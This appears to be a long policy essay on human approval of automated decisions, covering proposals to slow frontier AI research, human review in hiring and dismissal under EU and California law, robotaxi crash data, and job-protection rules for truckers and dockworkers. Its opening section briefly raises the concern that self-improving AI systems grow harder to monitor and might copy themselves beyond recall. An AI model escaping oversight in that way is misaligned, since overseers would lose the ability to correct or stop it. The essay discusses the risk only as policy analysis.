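Some of the people doing AI research want the delay that human approval causes, whereas in most disputes about approval both sides would like to reduce it. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, proposed such a delay. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Days later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in an essay for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on pace, and international cooperation.

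The concern is that AI systems are starting to help build their successors. If each generation arrives faster and only people check it, their checks will either delay the work or become a formality. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach systems that fully improve themselves, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Unlike a flawed proof, which can be withdrawn, a dangerous system that has copied itself elsewhere may be impossible to recall.

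Opponents answer that a slowdown also postpones the benefits, and that if a careful company stops, a careless one may take the lead. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety, so delaying it could delay safeguards.

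Suppose, for illustration, that delaying AI research by a month would cause 100,000 deaths because cures would arrive a month later. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than one in 80,000. That threshold is low, but nobody can measure a change in risk that small, and the same reasoning would justify delaying almost anything that someone could imagine ending the world. The reasoning also holds only if the delay lowers the risk rather than postponing it. A pause is therefore worth much more if people use it to build tests and controls that they would not otherwise have had in time.

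OpenAI's experience suggests that a partial slowdown would be hard to enforce. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible ability to carry out cyberattacks. The following week, the company's computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2% for other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction may have made Astra safer, but it hardly slowed training overall. An agreement to slow the whole field would have to limit total computing power and verify that limit across companies that have strong reasons to use their machines for other work.

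## Whether a person must decide on hiring and firing

A worker wrongly dismissed by software loses her pay until somebody corrects the mistake. Employers now use software at nearly every stage from application to dismissal, but the law requires a person at only a few of them. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool that automates part of management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

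### Where the law requires a person

Hiring often begins with software that reads résumés and ranks or rejects the applicants. Those who pass have an interview, sometimes with an AI voice agent, and someone chooses whom to hire. Once the new hires start work, other programs set their shifts, score their speed and attendance, and flag some of them for discipline or dismissal. The table compares the European Union's rules with a California law that takes effect in July 2027.

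| Step | European Union | California's new law |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and selection | A person must take part, unless an exception applies | No person required |
| Interview | No rule that a person must conduct it | No person required |
| Scheduling | A person must take part if the effect on the worker is serious, unless an exception applies | No person required |
| Discipline | The same, and a person must decide to suspend a platform worker | A person must corroborate the decision if it rests mainly on software |
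| Dismissal | A person must take part, unless an exception applies, and must always decide for platform workers | The same as for discipline |

New York City relies on system-level control for hiring. Employers there must commission bias audits of the hiring tools its law covers and tell candidates about the tools, but the law does not require a person to read each application.

### Article 22 and the Uber drivers

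The European column is based mostly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to serious decisions that software makes alone. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. So Article 22 often permits software to decide first, as long as a person is available to intervene afterwards.

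The contract exception matters most in hiring. In their guidelines on the article, European data protection regulators give the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. They also warn that a decision still falls under the article if human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

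Courts applied that test after Uber closed the accounts of drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's account that its staff had reviewed the cases, and so found that software had not decided alone. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the human review little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what its reviewers were qualified to judge, and ordered the company to explain the decisions to the drivers.

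In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank receiving it draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an employer who almost always dismisses the workers with the worst scores could not avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve each dismissal. American insurers' 1.2-second reviews would probably fail this test.

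The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive removes the exceptions for people who find work through apps. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and a worker who asks for a review must get a written answer with reasons within two weeks. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

### California's law

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act. Under the act, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), that person can use the data behind the software's output or other information, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews.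 If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

The employee must then get a written notice stating that the decision was based primarily on software and that a person corroborated it. The notice must also name someone she can contact for more information. She can ask for a description of her data that the system used.

The weak point is the word "or". National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads time cards and flags an employee as chronically absent when she is on protected leave. A reviewer who opens her personnel file will find the leave, but one who only rereads the time cards will see the same absences and can truthfully corroborate them, though the employer could still face a claim under leave-protection laws.

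The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) describes an earlier, stricter version of the bill from March 2026, which required an independent investigation whenever software assisted in a dismissal. By June the bill required one only when the employer relied primarily on software, and the final text replaced the investigation with corroboration. Lawmakers also removed independent contractors from the bill, so the law does not protect Californian Uber drivers in the same position as the drivers who won in Amsterdam.

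Business groups objected that the March draft treated a tool that informed 1% of a decision like one that informed 99%. The word "primarily" addresses this objection, but National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define it. Once someone shows that software played a part in a dismissal, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules, so cautious employers will probably have a person check everything.

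The same groups argued that the bill would discourage tools that can reduce human bias. Local governments said their union contracts already let workers appeal personnel decisions. Uber and Lyft said their drivers could already appeal under a 2020 ballot measure, and that the bill would make it harder to remove dangerous drivers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, partly because it required employers to give notice about "even the most innocuous tools".

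The unions that sponsored the law cite a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that sells help with résumés. It found that 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and that a fifth of those sometimes let it decide without human input. That would be about 12% of all managers, though a commercial poll is weak evidence. The penalty for breaking the law is $500 per violation. Workers can't sue under it directly, so enforcement depends largely on how many cases the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors take on.

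The law doesn't give a dismissed worker the right to have anyone reconsider her dismissal. She can contact a person for information, but that person has no duty to change the decision or even hear her account.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

California left hiring out, and the evidence gives some support for that choice. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and could ignore it.

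Hoffman and colleagues measured how long workers stayed. Turnover was a serious problem, since the median worker left after 99 days, the first weeks of which were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer.

"Discretion in Hiring" examines what happened when managers overrode a job test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. It counts an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. It then divides this count by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and openings, so that managers with different applicant pools can be compared fairly. Managers made 22% of the possible exceptions on average. Among managers at the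 same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

A manager might know something the test doesn't measure, such as how well an applicant spoke in the interview. If so, the workers hired as exceptions should outlast the ones passed over. This could be checked because some of the applicants whom managers had passed over were hired a month or more later. Among them, green applicants stayed 14% longer and yellow applicants 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. At the firms that measured output per hour, making exceptions didn't produce faster workers either.

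By the earlier override formula, these managers spoiled good recommendations more often than they corrected bad ones. But the study didn't randomly assign managers to override. Its data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned down the job would seem to have made an exception. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as openings, where this error is less likely.

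The 25% gain came with managers still making the hiring decision at every firm, so the study can't show how well the test would have done alone. The study is often cited as a reason to take the decision away from managers, and it does show how much of the gain can be lost when they override the test. At locations where managers made exceptions at the average rate, the test lengthened employment by about 26%. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, the gain was only about 9%.

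### AI interviewers

Another way to use software in hiring is to let it collect the evidence and leave the decision to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested this in *Voice AI in Firms* with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the firm had 70,884 applications and randomly assigned 67,056 of them to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, together with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

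Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. These rates are calculated over all applicants, so the similar increases in starts and 30-day retention mean that people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to last a month as the others who started. The AI helped recruiters find more suitable people, but there is no sign that each one was a better match.

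Applicants who spoke to the AI rated the interview about as highly as those who spoke to a person. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants with a choice picked the AI, possibly because it was more convenient. Applicants found the AI less natural, however, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews.

Recruiters took about twice as long to review an interview conducted by AI as one conducted by a colleague, so the human decision became the slow step, as it did with spinal scans. The experiment did not test letting AI choose whom to hire, so it gives no reason to remove that step. The AI also belonged to the recruitment firm, and thirty days is a short time in which to judge a hire.

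### Biased tools and reviewers who copy them

The job test and the AI interviewer both worked, but other hiring tools have had problems. The best-known failure is Amazon's experimental recruiting tool. By 2015 the company had found that it marked down women, because it had learned from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley's age discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers, go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Mobley says employers that use Workday rejected him more than 100 times. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the judge didn't decide whether it does.

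Some hiring tools measure very little. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a journalist, Hilke Schellmann, who consistently got high scores from one while reading it an irrelevant Wikipedia article in German. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) used constructed résumés to test screening in which one AI agent represents the candidate and another represents the employer. Some applications that passed on one run failed when the researchers repeated the same procedure. This inconsistency isn't bias, but it means a candidate can lose a job by chance.

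In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified white and non-white men for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose the two groups at about the same rate. When the researchers made the recommendations favour one race, people's choices shifted the same way, whichever race it was. With severe bias, people followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. The participants weren't professional recruiters and the hiring decisions weren't real, but the result suggests that a human reviewer who is supposed to catch a tool's bias can correct very little of it while giving the tool the appearance of human approval.

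Reviewers with more information might do better. The participants had little information beyond the résumés and the recommendation, while a manager dismissing an employee usually knows that person.

### What a person adds to a dismissal

A human reviewer may know a fact that the software lacks. Amazon put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score how safely people drove, and drivers complained that they lost points when another car cut them off. A supervisor who talks to the driver or watches the footage can learn who was at fault. Such new facts are the best argument for involving a person in dismissals, but they come mostly from the worker, so a reviewer who never speaks to the worker will often miss them.

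A manager who knows an automated decision is wrong also needs the power to overrule it. The Senate committee's analysis retells the story of Ibrahim Diallo, whom a computer system locked out of his workplace after a former manager failed to renew his contract in it. His new manager knew he should be working but couldn't stop the process. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay. The software was ordinary office automation following its rules, but he had no one who could overrule it.

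A person can also show mercy. Software may correctly record that an employee was late twelve times, and her manager may still decide to keep her because her mother was dying. Accuracy figures don't measure this, because the decision has no correct answer. But managers may make such exceptions for the people they like. Employers can limit this favouritism by asking managers to record their reasons and checking who benefits. The findings of Hoffman and colleagues are a limited warning here, because the managers they studied judged strangers and generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

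An employer can explain a dismissal by telling the worker which records counted against her, whether or not a person approved it. A manager who merely signed it may understand the reasons no better than she does. The worker still needs someone to appeal to, but that could be a different person, acting later.

### Whether an appeal would be enough

If most of the benefit of human review comes from appeals, an employer could let software dismiss people and have staff hear only the cases that workers contest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 dismissals and 100 of them are wrong. A manager who reviews every proposal for half an hour spends 500 hours, and if she catches half of the errors, 50 people are still wrongly dismissed.

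Now suppose nobody reviews the dismissals first, but 60% of the wrongly dismissed workers appeal, along with 20% of the others. That makes 240 appeals. The same 500 hours would allow about two hours for each, enough to hear the worker and call a witness. If 80% of the workers who are in the right win, 48 get their jobs back and 52 don't. The two arrangements are about equal, and the general rule is that appeals correct more errors than a first review when

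share of wronged workers who appeal × share of those who win > share of errors a first review catches

The result depends heavily on how many people appeal. If only 10% of the wrongly dismissed do, 92 of the 100 errors stand. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that only 0.2% of patients appeal a refusal, and at that rate appeals would correct almost no errors. Dismissed workers have more at stake than most of those patients, but some won't know that software made the decision, some will expect to lose, and some will need to find another job at once. Using both a first review and appeals is safer. If appeals worked equally well on the errors that the first review missed, only 26 wrong dismissals would stand, though this would take more staff time.

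Appeals also come after the harm. An employer can repay Diallo's three weeks of lost wages, but it can't undo any rent payment he missed, and he said his colleagues became distant after security guards escorted him out. Employers could instead delay a dismissal for, say, two weeks and let it take effect only if the worker doesn't object or a person hears the objection and upholds the dismissal. Staff would then review only the contested cases, before any harm is done. Where waiting is dangerous, as with a driver accused of assault, the company could suspend the worker on pay at once. The EU's directive goes further for platform workers by requiring a person to decide even uncontested cases.

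Workers may want a human decision even if an appeal would correct as many errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose repeatedly between two hiring systems with randomly varied features. Having a person make the final decision, instead of AI alone, raised the chance that they chose a system by about 27 percentage points. A right to human review after a rejection raised it by 16, and an explanation by 13. If these effects are additive, an automated system with both a right to human review and an explanation would be about as attractive as a human decision with neither.

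Participants also valued the right of appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more in the less accurate system. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people value the procedure partly for itself, which supports the defenders of a right to human consideration. But participants chose between descriptions of hiring systems, and nobody told them how often appeals succeed. People who face dismissal might weigh these things differently.

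An appeal is a poor safeguard in hiring. An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the software made a mistake or a better candidate was chosen, and by the time she finds out, someone else may have taken the job. She also can't see the pattern of rejections across thousands of applicants that would reveal bias to an auditor. Yet in the experiment, an independent bias audit added only 7 points to the chance that participants chose a system, less than any other safeguard offered.

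## Rules that keep a worker on a job a machine can do

Some rules require a person because lawmakers or unions want someone to keep the job. A law that requires a licensed driver in every autonomous truck can come from worry about crashes or wages, and its backers often give both reasons. New York state senator Pete Harckham has proposed such a law. Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights* quotes him saying that a driver on board is safer for everyone, and that automation threatens the livelihoods of nearly 80,000 New Yorkers.

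If a rule keeps a driver in the truck for safety, it should give her duties that affect safety, and it should end once trucks have a better safety record without her. If the rule is meant to protect her wage, the truck's record doesn't matter, and she could be paid without riding in it.

Few real rules fit either description exactly. A 2024 Kentucky law required a human on board automated trucks over 62,000 pounds, but only through July 2026. A Colorado bill from March 2026 would have expired after five years. An expiry date forces lawmakers to look at the rule again, which suggests some interest in evidence, but the date doesn't depend on evidence. A five-year requirement would keep drivers in trucks that proved safe in the second year, and it would end on schedule even if the trucks proved dangerous. A rule purely about safety would lapse when the crash data reached a set limit, as in staged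 permission.

### What the robotaxi data show

Robotaxis provide the best data on driving without a driver, and Emanuel's comparison of doctors with human drivers relies on that data. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The main peer-reviewed comparison covers the first 56.7 million of those miles. Waymo's researchers, Kusano and colleagues, published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They calculated a human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street that Waymo uses, which excludes freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, they raised the human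 injury rate to account for them. They then multiplied the human rate by Waymo's mileage to estimate how many crashes average drivers would have had.

Waymo applies the same method to its newer data. The table gives its counts up to June 2026. The intervals are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events. The calculation ignores any uncertainty in the human rate.

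| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
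| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

In the 2025 paper, Waymo reported crash reductions of 96% at intersections and 92% for pedestrians, so the results hardly changed as the mileage grew almost fivefold. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, as one would expect if other drivers often run into the back of the robotaxi. The counts include every crash, whoever caused it.

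### The dispute over the benchmark

People who doubt the results mostly question the choices behind the human figures, such as the correction for unreported injuries. Without that correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 74%. The correction is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities.

The average for human drivers also includes drunk, exhausted and distracted people. A robotaxi replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver, who is usually sober and may drive a newer car. Waymo says there are no public data good enough to compare its cars with professional drivers on a range of crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which insurance claims for injuries were 92% lower than for all human-driven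 vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models. Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

Robotaxis also spend some time empty, so they carry fewer people who could be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and late-night driving is riskier.

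These objections would reverse the result on injuries only if the drivers Waymo replaces were more than 5.6 times as safe as the benchmark. That seems very unlikely, even for sober professionals in new cars. The benchmark matters more for the size of the gain, which varies a lot between cities. The reduction in injury crashes was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

Showing that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers takes far more miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. By the earlier rule for clean records, a fleet would need about 224 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. A single death, even in a crash that someone else caused, would raise that to about 350 million. Waymo says it has too few miles to report a separate result for deaths. A lawmaker who wants a safety rule to lapse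 once there is enough evidence of safety would do better to base the test on serious injuries. Human drivers are in 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the streets where Waymo operates, so a company with none would need only about 14 million miles to show a lower rate.

### The cost of a year's delay

The basic calculation is

extra crashes = (human crash rate − machine crash rate) × miles delayed

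Suppose a city keeps out robotaxis that would have driven 20 million miles in a year, a little less than Waymo has driven in Austin so far. At Waymo's overall rates, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and its cars have 0.67. The delay would cause (3.77 − 0.67) × 20 = 62 extra injury crashes, about four of them serious. The total would be 121 at San Francisco's rates and 28 at Phoenix's.

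This assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a human. Some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and those trips add crashes. At the overall rates, robotaxis still reduce injuries as long as more than 18% of their miles replace human driving.

### RAND's early model of waiting

Before there were useful crash data, researchers had tried to estimate the harm from waiting. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared allowing automated cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, their model covered 500 scenarios that differed in how soon the cars arrived, how quickly people adopted them and how fast they improved.

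In nearly all the scenarios, allowing self-driving cars early saved more lives over 15 years than waiting did. Over 30 years, waiting led to anywhere from about the same number of deaths to more than half a million extra.

The result mostly follows from the setup. A car that is 10% safer saves some lives from its first day, and if cars learn from being on the road, early sales also bring the better cars sooner. Waiting can save more lives only if early sales delay the better cars, for instance because a terrible crash turns the public against them.

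About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. Under simple assumptions, automated cars driving a tenth of all miles would save about 350 lives a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers, and about 3,170 if they were 90% safer. Ten years of using the 10% safer cars would save about 3,500 lives, but a backlash that delayed the 90% safer cars by 15 months would cancel that gain.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, faced such a backlash in 2023. California suspended its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the business never recovered. But Waymo kept expanding, so the damage to the technology as a whole was limited.

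The choice that Kalra and Groves studied has mostly not arisen for robotaxis. Waymo's injury figures already pass the 75% standard, even at the low end of the interval. But the model's largest estimates remain untested, because they concern deaths and depend on millions of people using the cars. Waymo's total driverless mileage is less than a hundredth of 1% of what Americans drive in a year.

### Putting a driver back in the truck

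Unions have concentrated on heavy trucks, where there is less evidence about safety. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Heavy trucks weigh many times more and spend much of their time on highways. Safety is therefore a better reason for keeping a driver in an automated truck than in a robotaxi.

The longest fight has been in Colorado. In 2025 Governor Jared Polis vetoed a bill requiring human operators in autonomous trucks, writing that "driver error is the leading cause of accidents". According to CBS News' *Coloradans could vote on requiring human operators in autonomous trucks*, Nate McCarty, a truck driver and member of the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, objected that professional drivers have a much safer record than the general public. His objection is fair, because an automated truck should be compared with a professional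 trucker. McCarty also wanted the next generation to have a career like his.

In 2026 supporters tried to get around the governor by putting the question to voters. Lawmakers removed the provision for a public vote and sent him an ordinary bill in May, according to Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks*. The bill would require any autonomous truck over 26,000 pounds to have a person with a commercial licence on board, who would monitor the system and step in to prevent unsafe driving. Those duties fit a safety rule, but people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

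Alaska's House passed a similar bill for trucks over 10,000 pounds. Its supporters say nobody has proved that automated trucks can handle snow and ice, an objection that a winter of testing could answer. New York's bill was in a Senate committee in February.

Bills to allow driverless vehicles have struggled too. A Missouri bill passed the House but never got a final vote in the Senate. Teamsters Joint Council 25's *Illinois Teamsters Demand Lawmakers Reject Anti-Worker Waymo Bill* (2026) lists Minnesota, New York, Virginia, Washington state and Washington, D.C. as places that had recently cancelled or postponed plans to expand legalisation. It also quotes a driver who says the question is whether to protect good jobs or "replace them with machines".

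California's Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, wrote rules that let companies apply to test and run driverless heavy trucks, and in August 2026 the Teamsters sued to block the rules. The union claims they could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, 2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the suit a break with the union's history of adapting to new technology (*Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it*, 2026).

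A rule that requires a driver in a self-driving truck makes the company pay for both the software and the driver, which removes most of its reason to buy the software. Although the rule lets the truck drive itself, and so in principle preserves any safety benefit, it delays that benefit almost as surely as a ban would.

### The dockworkers' contract

The wage motive is much more open on the docks. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work after being promised a 62% raise over six years, which would take top hourly pay from $39 to $63. The dispute over automation wasn't settled until January 2025. Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, which the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), signed in March 2025.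 It runs until 30 September 2030.

The longshore contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction". Employers must consult the union much earlier before buying new technology, and disputes over that technology go to arbitration, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

Semi-automated cranes, which move containers part of the way around the yard on their own, are still allowed. A worker watching a video feed lifts and places the loads, and may handle several cranes at once. In return for using more of these cranes, employers must add one job per crane, including for those already in place. The Port of Virginia had 116 and planned 36 more, so the rule could mean about 152 jobs there.

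In New Jersey, the people in the new jobs will maintain the equipment instead of operating it. Nobody claims that they make the cranes' decisions safer. Recycling Today reports that Dennis Daggett, the union's second-in-command, wrote before the deal that the cranes were about "job elimination", not safety or productivity. The rule is meant to protect workers' pay, and because the union says so, employers can bargain over its price.

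### Whether automated terminals do more work

There is only weak evidence that automated ports are much more productive, so the ban on full automation may not cost shippers and consumers much. A 2021 report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of world capacity. According to Freight News, the report concluded that they were no more productive than conventional terminals, and that a port's size, location and organisation mattered more. *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025) compared 20 ports in and around the Mediterranean and found that automation alone didn't necessarily make a port more efficient, and that staff training and gradual investment also mattered.

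The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research for Congress, interviewed 34 ports, companies, unions and other groups for *Port Infrastructure* (2024). Most said automation can increase capacity, because automated cranes stack containers more densely. But two terminal operators said their automated equipment was still slower than ordinary equipment after several years. Some said it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost, by which time the equipment would be wearing out. GAO found too little research to draw broad conclusions.

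Studies of the same two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach reach different conclusions. Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union* reports that automation reduced dockworkers' work by about 536,000 hours a year, or roughly 270 full-time jobs, and that automated ports usually produce less. AJOT, a shipping trade journal, carried a contrasting claim that the two terminals handled far more containers per acre than their neighbours. Both could be right, since a terminal can store more containers per acre and still move each one more slowly.

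The employers' best example also suggests that the new cranes mostly save space rather than labor. According to USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024), one terminal nearly doubled its volume after it installed them, and its daily workforce rose from about 600 to nearly 1,200. If those figures are right, each worker handled about as many containers as before. Growing trade may also explain some of the new jobs.

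Safety is the clearest benefit. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month, some of them fatal, and had none in the months after it adopted automated cranes. Much of that benefit comes from keeping people away from heavy machines, and remotely operated cranes do that too. The contract therefore gives dockworkers much of the safety gain while protecting their jobs. A ban on driverless taxis allows no such compromise, because the job it protects is driving from inside the car.

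### What displaced workers lose

The savings from automation reach many people in small amounts, while a few workers bear most of the loss. That loss lasts much longer than the search for a new job. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms were still earning about 25% less years later than they would have otherwise. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimated that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over their lifetimes when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%.

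These workers mostly lost their jobs because their employers were in trouble, not because of automation. A dockworker might lose more, since few other jobs would pay him $63 an hour, and a young truck driver might lose less. Still, given these figures, a driver isn't unreasonable to oppose a technology that would make everyone else slightly better off.

Suppose a truck driver earns $60,000 a year and would lose 1.4 years' earnings, or $84,000, if she lost her job. A rule that keeps her in a truck that doesn't need a driver costs the company that much in 17 months, and $300,000 over five years. The company could compensate her in full and still save money, unless she does other useful work on the trip, such as securing the load or dealing with a breakdown.

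Delaying robotaxis also leads to more injuries, which the drivers don't choose and the companies don't pay for. If a full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year, keeping out 20 million robotaxi miles a year protects about 500 jobs but results in about 62 more injury crashes a year at the rates above. If those drivers earn $40,000 a year each, paying them all 1.4 years' earnings would cost $28 million, which a fee of 28 cents per robotaxi mile would cover in five years. The fee would raise fares noticeably, but it would compensate the drivers without the additional crashes.

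### Making the payment reliable

The workers' best objection to compensation is that they may never get it, whereas they are paid every week while a rule keeps their jobs. Once the machines are running, the drivers have nothing left to bargain with, and a later legislature can cut the fund.

In 1960 dockworkers negotiated a "container royalty", a charge on each ton of cargo, to make up for the work they lost when shipping moved to containers. Employers still pay it, and under the new contract they pay it on all cargo instead of only half of the cargo above a limit. Labor Notes expects the change to give each worker at the busiest ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year. The royalty gave workers a share of the gains while ports adopted containers, which transformed trade.

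The royalty survived partly because dockworkers can shut a port. Most ride-hailing drivers and many truckers have no union contract, so they would need a law to get what dockworkers can get by threatening to strike.

Retraining is the usual substitute for cash, and its record is mixed. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied an American programme that offers training and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Workers who got this help earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who were refused it, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. The gain is real but probably too small to replace a dockworker's wage. Caltrans, California's transport department, found that the successful cases at ports combined retraining with early talks and transition terms that workers could enforce.

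A state could do something similar for truck drivers. To get and keep a permit for driverless trucks, a company would have to pay a fee per mile into a fund for the drivers it displaced. The state could then base its safety test for removing the driver on crash data alone.

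## Whether defenders of human-centred design romanticise human limits

Defenders of human-centred design usually claim that a human decision contains something worth keeping, such as judgment, care or responsibility, even where a machine is more accurate. By contrast, a union can argue for keeping a driver in an automated truck to protect her wage without claiming that she drives better than the software. The defenders' critics suspect that their claim is mostly sentiment, and that patients, applicants and claimants suffer for it.

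### The charge

Critics complain that defenders of human-centred design describe slowness as deliberation and call it judgment when someone treats two similar people differently. They say defenders excuse a person's mistakes as human, although the wrong drug harms a patient just as much whoever prescribes it. In the critics' view, defenders also compare real software, with all its recorded faults, to an imaginary doctor who has plenty of time and knows every patient well. Critics add that when a machine learns to do what defenders said only people could do, defenders name some other ability instead.

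It is easy to find defenders of human-centred design who romanticise human limits. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine specialists, published an ethics paper in 2026. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports the College's view that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values over time. A doctor who meets a patient once can't do that either, and many adults have no regular doctor.

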